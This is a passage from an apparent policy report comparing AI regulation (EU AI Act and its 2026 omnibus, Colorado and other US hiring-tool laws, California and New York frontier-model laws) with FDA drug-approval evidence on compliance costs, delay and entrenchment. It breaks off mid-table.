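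Under the EU AI Act, the developer of hiring software does the conformity assessment itself. Among the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. Self-assessment is even less independent than the audits in the Gujarat experiment, which showed how unreliable audits can be when the company picks the auditor. An outsider checks the developer's assessment only if a regulator asks for the file.

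These duties were due to apply to hiring, lending and similar software on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley (2026) stresses that the omnibus left in place the Act's bans and its rules for general-purpose models, which already applied. The omnibus also added a ban on systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children.

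The European Union concedes part of the burden objection in the preamble to its omnibus law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected." The preamble attributes this to delays in both the technical standards that would tell developers how to prove compliance and the national authorities that would supervise them. A developer might have had to show that its software was accurate enough before anyone had settled which tests would count. The burden in that case came from governments missing their own deadlines, so it is little evidence of what the duties would cost with the standards in place. The delay also means that people whom hiring software rejects will wait 16 months longer for the new protections.

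The omnibus also clarifies that a developer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same design with no additional obligations until it makes a significant change. If one company launches a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027 and a rival launches a similar one in January 2028, only the rival has to comply. The rule itself gives incumbents a small advantage and a reason to put off improvements. The advantage may not last long, since software companies change their products often.

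A developer can argue that a system on the EU's high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed that developers claiming this exemption no longer have to register, but Parliament and the member states kept the requirement and simplified the form. These developers will therefore have to put their claims on record, whereas in New York nobody can tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

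### Where the cost estimates come from

Most of the cost figures in circulation for the EU AI Act go back to one study, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The European Commission hired CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to produce it, and published it alongside the draft Act in April 2021. Headlines reduced it to one number, as in DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* (2021), which gave the figure as a share of total AI investment costs.

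The headline left out that the 17% applied to a high-risk system and assumed a developer that did none of the required work already. For the study's example system, which cost €170,000 to develop, 17% is about €29,000.

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the EU AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. It also estimated that a company with €10 million in revenue would pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system, reducing its profit by 40%.

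Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had all worked on the Commission's study, published a rebuttal that September. They objected that the think tank had applied the 17% to AI spending that the high-risk duties would not affect, since they expected only about a tenth of systems to be high-risk. They also pointed out that many companies already test and document their software as good practice or because their customers require it, so only the extra work counts as a cost of the law.

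In the explanatory text of its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated costs below 17% of the system's cost, even for a high-risk system. It expected the developer of a €170,000 system to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, and the deployer to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The total for the first year is €14,000 to €22,500, or about 8% to 13% of the system's cost.

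The total cost is the amount invested in AI, times the share of it that goes into high-risk systems, times 17%, times the share of the required work that companies don't already do. The dispute is mostly about the two shares. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical €10 billion of investment.

| Assumptions | Share that is high-risk | Share of the work still to do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
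| Every system is high-risk and no company has started | 100% | 100% | €1.7 billion |
| A tenth of systems are high-risk and companies already do half the work | 10% | 50% | €85 million |

The first total is 20 times the second. The difference in coverage accounts for a factor of ten, and the work developers already do accounts for a factor of two. The half in the second row is a guess, because nobody has measured how much of the work European developers already do. If they did none of it, the second total would still be only €170 million.

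Surveys of companies give some reason to think that more than a tenth of AI systems are high-risk. In 2022 the German organisation appliedAI and several partners surveyed 113 European AI start-ups, and a third of them expected their systems to be high-risk. If companies had not already done any of the required work, that share would bring the total in the table to about €560 million. But the start-ups were judging an early draft, before lawmakers added the exemption for narrow tasks, and companies that oppose a law have a reason to give pessimistic answers about it. In 2023 appliedAI classified 106 AI systems that companies use. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not decide on the other 40%. This uncertainty also costs money, because a company that can't tell whether the law covers its product has to pay a lawyer to find out.

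Most of the estimated €400,000 for a small company was the cost of setting up a quality management system from nothing. That cost is largely fixed, so it bears on the entrenchment objection in a way that the 17% does not. A company that already runs such a system, as makers of medical devices must, would pay far less. The original Act let only microenterprises, the smallest companies, use a simplified quality management system. The omnibus extends that option to all small and medium-sized companies and reduces paperwork for companies that have just outgrown that category.

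The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that became the omnibus law, was part of a package that also covered data protection and the reporting of cybersecurity incidents. The Commission forecast that the whole package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, so the AI Act's share is smaller. The forecast counts only savings to businesses. Part of the saving from a delay is temporary. If complying costs a developer €30,000 at the start and €10,000 a year afterwards, a 16-month delay saves about €13,000 in running costs but only postpones the €30,000.

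All these estimates predate the tools that companies now build on general-purpose models. A small firm can build a hiring assistant on a rented large model and may spend much less than €170,000. The cost of documenting and testing the assistant would not fall in proportion, so the 17% estimate could be too low for such a product even if it was right in 2021.

### One hiring tool in Milan

Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that ranks job applicants, and a bank in Milan uses it to choose whom to interview. The bank already has duties under the GDPR, because it handles applicants' personal data, and under EU anti-discrimination law. The table sorts the main duties by whether the AI Act repeats them.

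| Task | Under the AI Act | Under other EU law | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks to applicants | The vendor, throughout the product's life | The bank, before it uses the data in a risky way | Partly, since the bank can reuse the vendor's information |
| Tell applicants about the tool | The bank | The bank | Yes, though one notice can cover both |
| Explain a decision on request | The bank | The bank, for automated decisions | Yes, but the AI Act's duty gives way where other EU law grants the same right |
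| Involve a person | The vendor designs for it and the bank provides the staff | The bank, if the software would otherwise decide alone | Partly |
| Guard against hacking | The vendor | Both companies | Yes, though meeting the EU's cybersecurity rules for products can count for the AI Act |
| Keep records | Technical files and logs | A register of how the bank uses personal data | Partly |
| Report failures | Serious incidents | Data breaches, within 72 hours | Seldom, because the two duties cover different events |
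| Test for bias | The vendor | A ban on discrimination, with no set test | No |
| Run a quality system, assess conformity and register | The vendor | Nothing equivalent | No |

Three of the nine tasks repeat an existing duty in full, so the companies can largely do that work once. The tasks with no equivalent are probably the most expensive, and the vendor has to do them. The layering claim is therefore right that a company faces several sets of rules at once, but most of the AI Act's cost for this tool would come from new duties. Critics can still argue that the new duties aren't worth the money, but they need evidence on what bias tests and quality systems achieve.

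Two laws can also conflict, which is worse for a company than duplicated work. To find out whether its tool marks down applicants from ethnic minorities, the vendor needs to know which applicants belong to one, but the GDPR restricts the use of that data. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The omnibus gives the same permission to deployers and to developers of other systems. The data must be strictly necessary, and the company has to delete it once it has corrected the bias. Applicants still don't have to reveal anything, so missing data will remain a problem, as it was for New York's auditors when applicants did not state their race.

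For products, the overlap was more serious. A factory machine with an AI safety component was subject to both the AI Act's high-risk rules and the EU's machinery law. The omnibus exempts such machines from most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. For other products, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing laws give equal or better protection, and it can then limit the AI Act's duties there. If the Commission applies that condition strictly, it will reduce paperwork without weakening protection. Companies won't know how much relief they will get until it decides.

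### Colorado rewrites a law that never applied

Colorado's 2024 law required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. They also had to document their systems, disclose their use and write impact assessments, which evaluate a system's likely effects on people. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The law was to apply from 1 February 2026, but the legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026 in a special session in August 2025.

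On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act. It argued that the duty to prevent discrimination would force it to change what its chatbot Grok says, violating the constitutional right to free speech. It also argued that the law regulated conduct outside Colorado, left key terms too vague, and treated people unequally by exempting efforts to increase diversity. The United States Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026), a federal judge put enforcement on hold until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Both sides had asked for the delay. No court has ruled on xAI's arguments.

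Less than three weeks later, on 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both laws, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) describes support for the new one as broad and bipartisan. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the replacement drops mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments, detailed disclosures and the duty of reasonable care. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the law now covers automated tools that "materially influence" a decision about a consumer.

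The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. For example, a landlord in Denver might use software that scores prospective tenants, and the software might give a woman a low score because of the eviction of someone with the same name. The landlord must have a prominent notice that it uses such a tool. If it turns her down, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played and how she can find out which data it used. She can then correct the record and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

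The new law defines "meaningful human review", which none of the policies in Green's collection did. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, look at the underlying evidence, know the tool's limitations and not default to its output. This wording answers some of Green's criticism, but he would still ask for proof that reviewers can do all this, and the law does not require that proof.

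Lawmakers also reduced duplication in two ways. A bank that refuses someone a loan already has to give reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Colorado lets that notice count if it also contains what the state requires. The bank sends one letter instead of two, and the applicant still gets all the required information. For hospitals, clinics and health insurers covered by the federal health privacy law, the new Colorado law removes most duties except in employment decisions. The federal law mainly protects the confidentiality of medical information and doesn't give patients a human review of an algorithm's decision, so the exemption removes more than duplicate paperwork. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objects that many of the industries most likely to use these tools are exempt.

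EPIC also criticises how the law will be enforced. People can't sue under it, although they keep their rights under existing laws against discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he generally has to give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, on the assumption that the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. The law will apply for only half of that year, but it covers hiring, lending, housing, insurance and public benefits across the state. New York's consumer agency had only one law on hiring software to enforce, and it blamed its weak record partly on having no extra staff. From 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases he has brought and how many companies he has let correct a violation, so outsiders will be able to see how much enforcement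 takes place.

Businesses still consider the new law burdensome. In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the state has published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost, and asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final version. Crenshaw also notes that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" doesn't bind him. Both points are reasonable, although anyone could request an analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

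Colorado adopted the final rules in November 2026. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI then had 28 days to ask for an injunction, and the hold on enforcement carries over to the new law. If xAI files, the law could take effect on 1 January but be unenforceable.

In Colorado, then, the burden objection prevailed politically although nobody had measured the burden. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, two scholars of technology governance, defend this kind of rewriting in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. They argue that nobody yet knows AI's long-term effects, so lawmakers should expect to revise their rules and build learning into the process. Their argument is a good answer to Dickinson's worry that bad rules are hard to repeal, since Colorado did so in two years. But lawmakers need evidence to learn from, and nobody had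 yet complied with the duties that Colorado dropped. The EU's case for delay is stronger in this respect, because the standards were visibly missing.

### Four rulebooks for one American employer

An American company that uses one hiring tool nationwide faces a similar problem across states and cities. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a briefing by two lawyers who advise employers, describes the rules in Illinois, New York City and Connecticut. The table also includes Colorado.

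| | New York City | Illinois | Colorado | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | July 2023 | January 2026 | January 2027, with enforcement on hold | October 2027 |
| When the law covers a tool | Its score outweighs every other criterion or decides alone | An employer uses AI in a covered employment decision | Its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result | Its output is a substantial factor |
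| Tell applicants or staff | Yes | Yes, with details still to come | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Explain a rejection | No | No | Yes | No |
| Human reconsideration | No | No | Yes, where commercially reasonable | No |

The notice requirements overlap most, and combining them would cost little. A company could write one notice containing everything the four places require and show it to every applicant. Only one place requires an audit, and only one requires an explanation, so those duties don't overlap.

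The second row is harder because the four places define covered tools differently. If a recruiter gives a tool's ranking the same weight as an interview, Illinois and Colorado probably cover the tool, Connecticut may, and New York doesn't. Treating the tool as covered everywhere would simplify notices, but the company would then have to pay for an audit in New York and publish the result, so it has good reason to have a lawyer study the definition instead. Illinois's ban on AI that has a discriminatory effect already applies, but by June 2026 the state had postponed the rules on what its notices must contain, so employers have a duty whose details they don't know.

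The lawyers' briefing gives no cost estimates. Colorado's new law, Illinois's amendments and Connecticut's law leave employers liable for discrimination whichever tool they use. For an employer that already checks its hiring for bias, as it should under older law, the extra work is mainly notices, record-keeping and legal advice.

### What overlapping regulators cost

The best evidence that overlapping regulation itself does harm comes from outside AI. In *Regulatory Fragmentation* (2025), the finance scholars Joseph Kalmenovitz, Michelle Lowry and Ekaterina Volkova studied the effects of several US federal agencies overseeing the same subject. They used the text of the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices, to measure how widely each subject was spread among agencies. They then estimated each company's exposure to this fragmentation from the subjects that mattered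 to its business.

Companies with more fragmented oversight had higher costs and lower productivity, profitability and growth. Fewer new companies entered fragmented industries, and small companies were more likely to leave them, which supports the entrenchment objection as well as the burden objection. Repetition and inconsistency between agencies both contributed, but inconsistency mattered more. That matches the hiring example, where an employer can reuse one notice in four places but still faces four different definitions.

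The study can't show how large the effect would be for AI laws. Companies weren't randomly assigned to several regulators, and subjects that attract many agencies may differ in other ways that also raise costs. The study covers federal agencies, whereas the American rules on hiring tools come from states and cities. It also measures the costs of fragmentation to companies but not the benefits of a second regulator, which the Cruise case illustrated.

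Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that layers of rules build up because governments regulate new technologies through laws written for other industries and purposes. They call the result "regulatory debt", after "technical debt", the shortcuts that programmers take to meet a deadline and that make every later change harder. One of their examples is the use of export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. They want Congress to stop stretching old laws and create an expert agency with rules on safety testing, competition and data.

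This is nearly the opposite of Dickinson's view that general laws can absorb new technology and that new statutes create the duplication. The laws on hiring tools partly support both views. Illinois and Connecticut amended old human rights statutes to cover AI, and their provisions now differ from each other and from New York's, as Ramzanali and Lenhart would expect. But the EU did roughly what Ramzanali and Lenhart recommend. It passed a law specifically for AI and created a central office for it, and two years later it had to amend that law, partly because it overlapped with the rules for machinery. A new law for a technology doesn't prevent overlapping duties unless someone also decides which older duties it replaces.

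The same applies to a new American agency. If it took over other agencies' powers over AI, companies would have fewer inconsistent rules to follow. If Congress left those powers where they are, the agency would be one more regulator, and the results of Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova suggest that this would burden small companies most.

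## Drug approval in the United States since 1962

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale, is an obvious model for a new American AI agency. Supporters of licensing AI models cite the disastrous drugs that the FDA kept out of American pharmacies, and opponents cite medicines that arrived late or never. Economists have studied the FDA's strict checks before sale for more than 50 years, much longer than they have studied any other oversight that people compare with AI rules.

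### What Congress changed

Under a 1938 law, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. It could start selling the drug unless the agency objected within a fixed period, normally 60 days. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on a complaint that companies were charging high prices for minor variants of old drugs by exaggerating what the variants could do.

Congress would probably not have acted on that complaint without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market because its maker had tested it inadequately. But the law hardly controlled experimental use, and it did not require doctors to tell patients that a drug was experimental. The political scientist Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental"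 tablets and gave the drug to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reportedly pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who took these tablets early in pregnancy.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required companies to prove, using well-controlled studies, that a drug is effective as well as safe. They removed the deadline for the FDA's decision, limited advertising to effects the FDA had accepted, and gave the agency control over tests on people. Applications became much longer. Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a drug in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

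The thalidomide case supports only part of the 1962 law. The older safety check had already kept the drug off the market, and the new controls on testing addressed how the ten American babies were harmed. The requirement to prove that a drug works would have made no difference, because thalidomide did work as a sedative. Economists have criticised that requirement more than any other part of the law.

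### Peltzman's missing drugs

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. He counted only new chemical entities, meaning compounds that nobody had sold before. He assumed that companies decide how many compounds they want on the market from its size, measured by prescriptions sold and spending on doctors, and that each year they close part of the gap:

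new drugs in a year = k × (compounds wanted − compounds already available)

Data for 1948 to 1962 gave a k of about 0.67, meaning that if companies wanted 60 more compounds than existed, about 40 would appear that year. The model explained 80% of the variation in those years, including a slump from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Its fit to that slump is relevant to the FDA's later objection that the decline had begun before 1962.

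Peltzman's model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but companies introduced about 16. He attributed the whole difference to the 1962 law.

Peltzman then estimated the cost to consumers, using the gap between what buyers would have paid for new drugs and what they did pay. At 1970 prices, the missing drugs cost consumers $300 million to $400 million a year, and weaker competition among existing drugs cost them about $50 million more. But people also wasted less money on useless drugs. He put that saving at no more than $100 million to $150 million a year and thought the true figure was less than half that. He compared the net effect to a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

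This is a burden objection, since Peltzman accepted that the law had reduced waste. He also claimed that the FDA had not picked out the bad drugs, which is closer to a futility objection. He wrote that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same data. The table shows three of his comparisons.

| Test | Drugs introduced before the law | Drugs introduced after it |
|---|---|---|
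| Share of prescriptions in their drug category, one year and four years after launch | 8.3%, then 8.3% | 4.9%, then 3.8% |
| On the list of drugs that the state pays for, Illinois | 31% | 27% |
| On the same kind of list, California | 43% | 29% |
| Doubtful, or no better than a cheaper drug, according to the American Medical Association (AMA) | 20% | 10% |

If exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, sales of the older drugs should have dropped as doctors found out, but sales held steady. State committees did not prefer the newer drugs either. However, the share of drugs that the AMA's reviewers doubted (last row) was half as large after the law as before it, a difference that chance would produce about 7% of the time. Peltzman replied that the money wasted on doubtful drugs was about a third of the value of all new drugs in both periods. But the AMA test was the only one of the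 three that used a published review of the medical evidence on each drug, so his claim that the newer drugs were no better is less secure than his claim that there were fewer of them.

### Criticisms and the British comparison

Sales show a drug's value only if buyers can judge it. Seidman points out that doctors choose prescription drugs but neither pay for them nor take them. Doctors also can't learn much from a few dozen patients, because a patient who recovers after taking a useless pill looks the same as one the pill cured. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Gaylord Nelson made this point by citing a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should rarely use it. But Peltzman had some evidence that doctors do learn. The 16 older drugs that the AMA doubted lost about 13% of their market share each year.

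The study also provides little evidence about the products for which the law may have done the most good. Besides new compounds, companies launched about 298 new products a year before 1962 and 94 a year afterwards. About four-fifths combined existing ingredients. The AMA criticised many combinations because typically only one ingredient acted on a given symptom. Peltzman found that sales of these products also held up, but he did not use the AMA's reviews to estimate how much money people wasted on them.

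The most important criticism is that Peltzman's forecast of what would have happened without the 1962 law didn't account for anything else that made drugs harder to discover or develop. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas make this objection in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Companies might have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law required, and better safety tests might have raised costs anyway. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if the FDA's whole staff "had gone fishing" for a couple of years.

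Grabowski and his co-authors compared the United States with Britain, where companies faced the same scientific problems but did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which suggests that American regulation accounted for a factor of about two. In their more careful estimates, regulation raised the cost of each new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total increase.

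This weakens Peltzman's estimate less than it may seem. Assuming companies would have spent the same amount on research without the law, multiplying his 16 new drugs a year by 1.8 to 2.3 gives roughly 29 to 37, compared with the 41 he forecast. The British comparison probably understates the law's effect, because Britain tightened its own safety rules in 1963 and British companies also had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America. Spillovers cause the same problem in studies of the GDPR.

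The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available to patients in Britain and the United States. According to Seidman, he found that Britain had more new drugs, got them sooner, and had suffered little from the extra side effects. In 1973 FDA officials told Nelson's subcommittee that Americans were missing no significant drug known to be safe and effective. A year later the head of the agency's drug bureau retracted its earlier statements on the subject. The FDA had approved no new heart or circulation drug between 1968 and 1972, and staff members blamed one official who distrusted the companies and could block approvals alone. Some of the delay therefore came from how the agency worked and could have been fixed without changing the law.

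### Small and large drug companies

Evidence on entrenchment is usually indirect, but Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated the FDA's effects separately for companies with small and large research budgets. He again used British trends to estimate what would have happened without the American rules. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating" falls in research productivity. The largest companies apparently benefited from regulation because weaker competition increased their sales.

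A fixed compliance cost is a likely reason. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a new drug cost $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972, and a company has to pay for the trials whether or not the drug sells widely. Peltzman found that after 1962 companies aimed their important new drugs at larger markets, averaging 3.5% of all prescriptions instead of 1.8%. American companies also began launching more of their discoveries in Britain before the United States, which would have been easier for companies that already had a British subsidiary.

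Thomas's result supports the entrenchment objection more strongly than anything in the GDPR studies, because it includes a gain for the largest companies as well as a loss for the small ones. It doesn't show that the industry captured the FDA, since a neutral regulator could also favour established companies by deciding faster on applicants whose work it already knows. Peltzman concluded that the amendments had not hurt drug producers as a whole but were hard to explain as a disguised cartel. This is compatible with Thomas's result if large companies gained what small ones lost. The size of Thomas's effect depends on Britain being a good guide to what small American companies would have achieved without the amendments.

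### Paying for faster review

In 1992 the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies fees in return for reviewing their applications faster. The agency worked to deadlines again, but a drug no longer went on sale automatically if the agency missed one. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found that approval times fell from 24.2 to 14.2 months between 1991 and 2002. They attribute about two-thirds of the fall, six to seven months, to the fees, with most of that reduction coming by 1997.

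Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that this faster access was worth 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Their extreme upper limit on the harm was 56,000 life-years lost to drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. The lowest estimate of the benefit is more than three times that limit.

The researchers calculated these life-years by estimating the economic gain from earlier sales and converting it into an equivalent amount of health, not by counting people who survived. Philipson and Sun give the gain as $18 billion to $31 billion, which equals 180,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 each, so the two sets of figures are probably the same estimate in different units. They put the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Subtracting the highest cost from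 the lowest benefit leaves a gain of only $1.4 billion.

The upper limit on harm may be too high, because it attributes all the harm from withdrawn drugs to the fees, although a slower review would have approved some of them too. It also leaves out drugs that stayed on sale and turned out to be more dangerous than doctors had thought, which could make it too low.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues at Harvard studied 313 drugs, 97 of which the FDA had approved within two months of its deadline, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*. Of those 97, 14 later left the market or had to carry the most serious type of warning, compared with seven of the other 216. At the other drugs' rate, about three of the 97 would have had such problems, so there were about 11 more than expected. The 14 included the painkiller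 Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The FDA disputed these figures. CTV News reports that the agency's own count showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved near the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Harvard researchers rechecked their numbers and stood by them. Carpenter conceded that nobody can show two more months would have made the difference for any single drug. Difficult applications may also take longer, so riskier drugs could cluster near the deadline even if nobody rushed the reviews.

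Philipson and his co-authors compared the faster system with a slower one, while Carpenter compared drugs within the faster system. User fees could have done more good than harm overall even if the deadlines led to some bad approvals. If so, Congress could keep the extra reviewers and loosen the deadlines. Carpenter favoured relying less on deadlines.

### Harm from delay and harm prevented

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, note that the FDA holds companies to strict standards of evidence, but there is no agreed method for evaluating the agency's own performance. One reason is that the two kinds of harm leave different kinds of evidence.

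Researchers can estimate the harm from delaying a drug once it is on sale, using trials to measure how well it works and prescriptions to estimate how many people need it. If a heart drug prevents 6,000 deaths a year and goes on sale ten months late, the delay leads to about 5,000 deaths. The harm that the FDA prevented is harder to estimate, because researchers would need to know what a rejected drug would have done to people who never took it. Often there is no rejected drug to study, because a company that expects a weak compound to fail the FDA's tests drops it before applying for approval.

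Rare disasters are even harder to count, which was also the difficulty in judging Cruise's repair. If a disaster on the scale of thalidomide would happen once every 25 years on average without strict checks, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of a decade passing without one. Thalidomide was unusual because other countries sold it and the United States did not, so their experience showed what could have happened had the United States approved it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, complains in *Deadly Overcaution* that the FDA's defenders always go back to the event that led to the rules, but they have few other examples they could count.

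Some harm from strict checks is invisible too. Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman answered that his estimate depended as much on drugs that nobody had developed, and Nelson said that in that case the study was useless. The economists Chorniy and Bailey later found that companies have on average one fewer drug in development for categories of illness where the FDA's review takes three months longer. That is some evidence of the missing drugs, but difficult illnesses may slow both reviewers and researchers.

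Congress also sees the two harms differently. Victims of a dangerous drug can testify, but patients who died before a better one was approved seldom knew it existed. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he could not find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug. Published estimates are therefore likely to understate the benefits of strict checks, and politicians are likely to demand too much caution.

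On balance, the evidence suggests that the FDA was slower than it needed to be before 1992, and that paying for more reviewers helped. It doesn't settle whether companies should have to prove that their drugs work. Peltzman wanted to repeal the amendments. Wardell wanted to keep a regulator but allow some drugs to be sold earlier and monitor them closely afterwards. No study has compared Wardell's system with the current one.

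### How AI differs from drugs

The FDA approves a fixed compound for stated uses, whereas AI developers keep changing their products after release. A regulator could review every significant change, but that would delay fixes as well as changes that introduce faults. Cruise recalled its software five weeks after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian, and reviewing the fix at the FDA's 2002 pace would have taken more than a year. The regulator could instead approve the developer's procedure for testing changes, which relies more on the developer's honesty.

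AI also has no agreed equivalent of a clinical trial. Researchers can test a drug by giving it to a random half of a group of patients with the same illness and comparing the two halves on an outcome chosen in advance. This works because the company makes a specific claim, such as that the drug lowers blood pressure. The developer of a loan-scoring model makes a similarly specific claim, so a bank could send applications at random to the model or to its staff and compare repayments on the loans each approved. A general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses, and no single outcome would show that it works or is safe. Without an accepted test, a licensing agency would have to rely on its officials' judgement, and such reliance allowed one sceptic to delay heart drugs for years.

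A drug mainly endangers the person who takes it, and since 1962 people in drug trials have had to consent. A hiring tool can harm applicants who don't know it exists, and a trial that measured only the satisfaction of the tool's customers would not detect that harm.

Monitoring after release, which Wardell wanted for drugs, should be easier for AI that runs on the developer's own computers. The developer can see how people use it, change it for everyone within hours, or switch it off. The developer can do none of this with a model that people have downloaded to their own machines.

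## Frontier AI laws and the largest laboratories

AI companies can release a model without anyone's approval, unlike drug companies, which need the FDA's approval to sell a drug in the United States. California, New York and Illinois have passed lighter laws for frontier models, which require the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules and to report serious failures to the state. Critics object that companies will write rules that change nothing, or that the biggest laboratories welcome the laws because smaller rivals will struggle to comply.

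California counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 116 days to do that many. Only a few companies train models on that scale.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, would have required much more. Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train would have had to keep the ability to shut them down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care against mass casualties or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller specialised models might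 be just as dangerous. Nobody could test this backfire objection because the bill never became law.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then tried a milder approach. His July 2025 proposals centred on transparency and on protecting employees who report dangers (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). Newsom signed the resulting bill that September, ending what The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* calls a years-long lobbying battle.

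Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does in that case, how it protects its models from theft and how it handles incidents. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The company must follow its framework, make no materially false statements about it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Smaller developers of frontier models only have to publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

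New York made a similar retreat. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the March 2026 amendment brought it into line with California's law, which contains no such bar. Illinois followed with SB 315, which added a requirement for an independent audit.

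In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced a bill limited to frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925). The FRONTIER Act goes furthest of the four measures.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | Federal bill, FRONTIER Act |
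|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | The same revenue line | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
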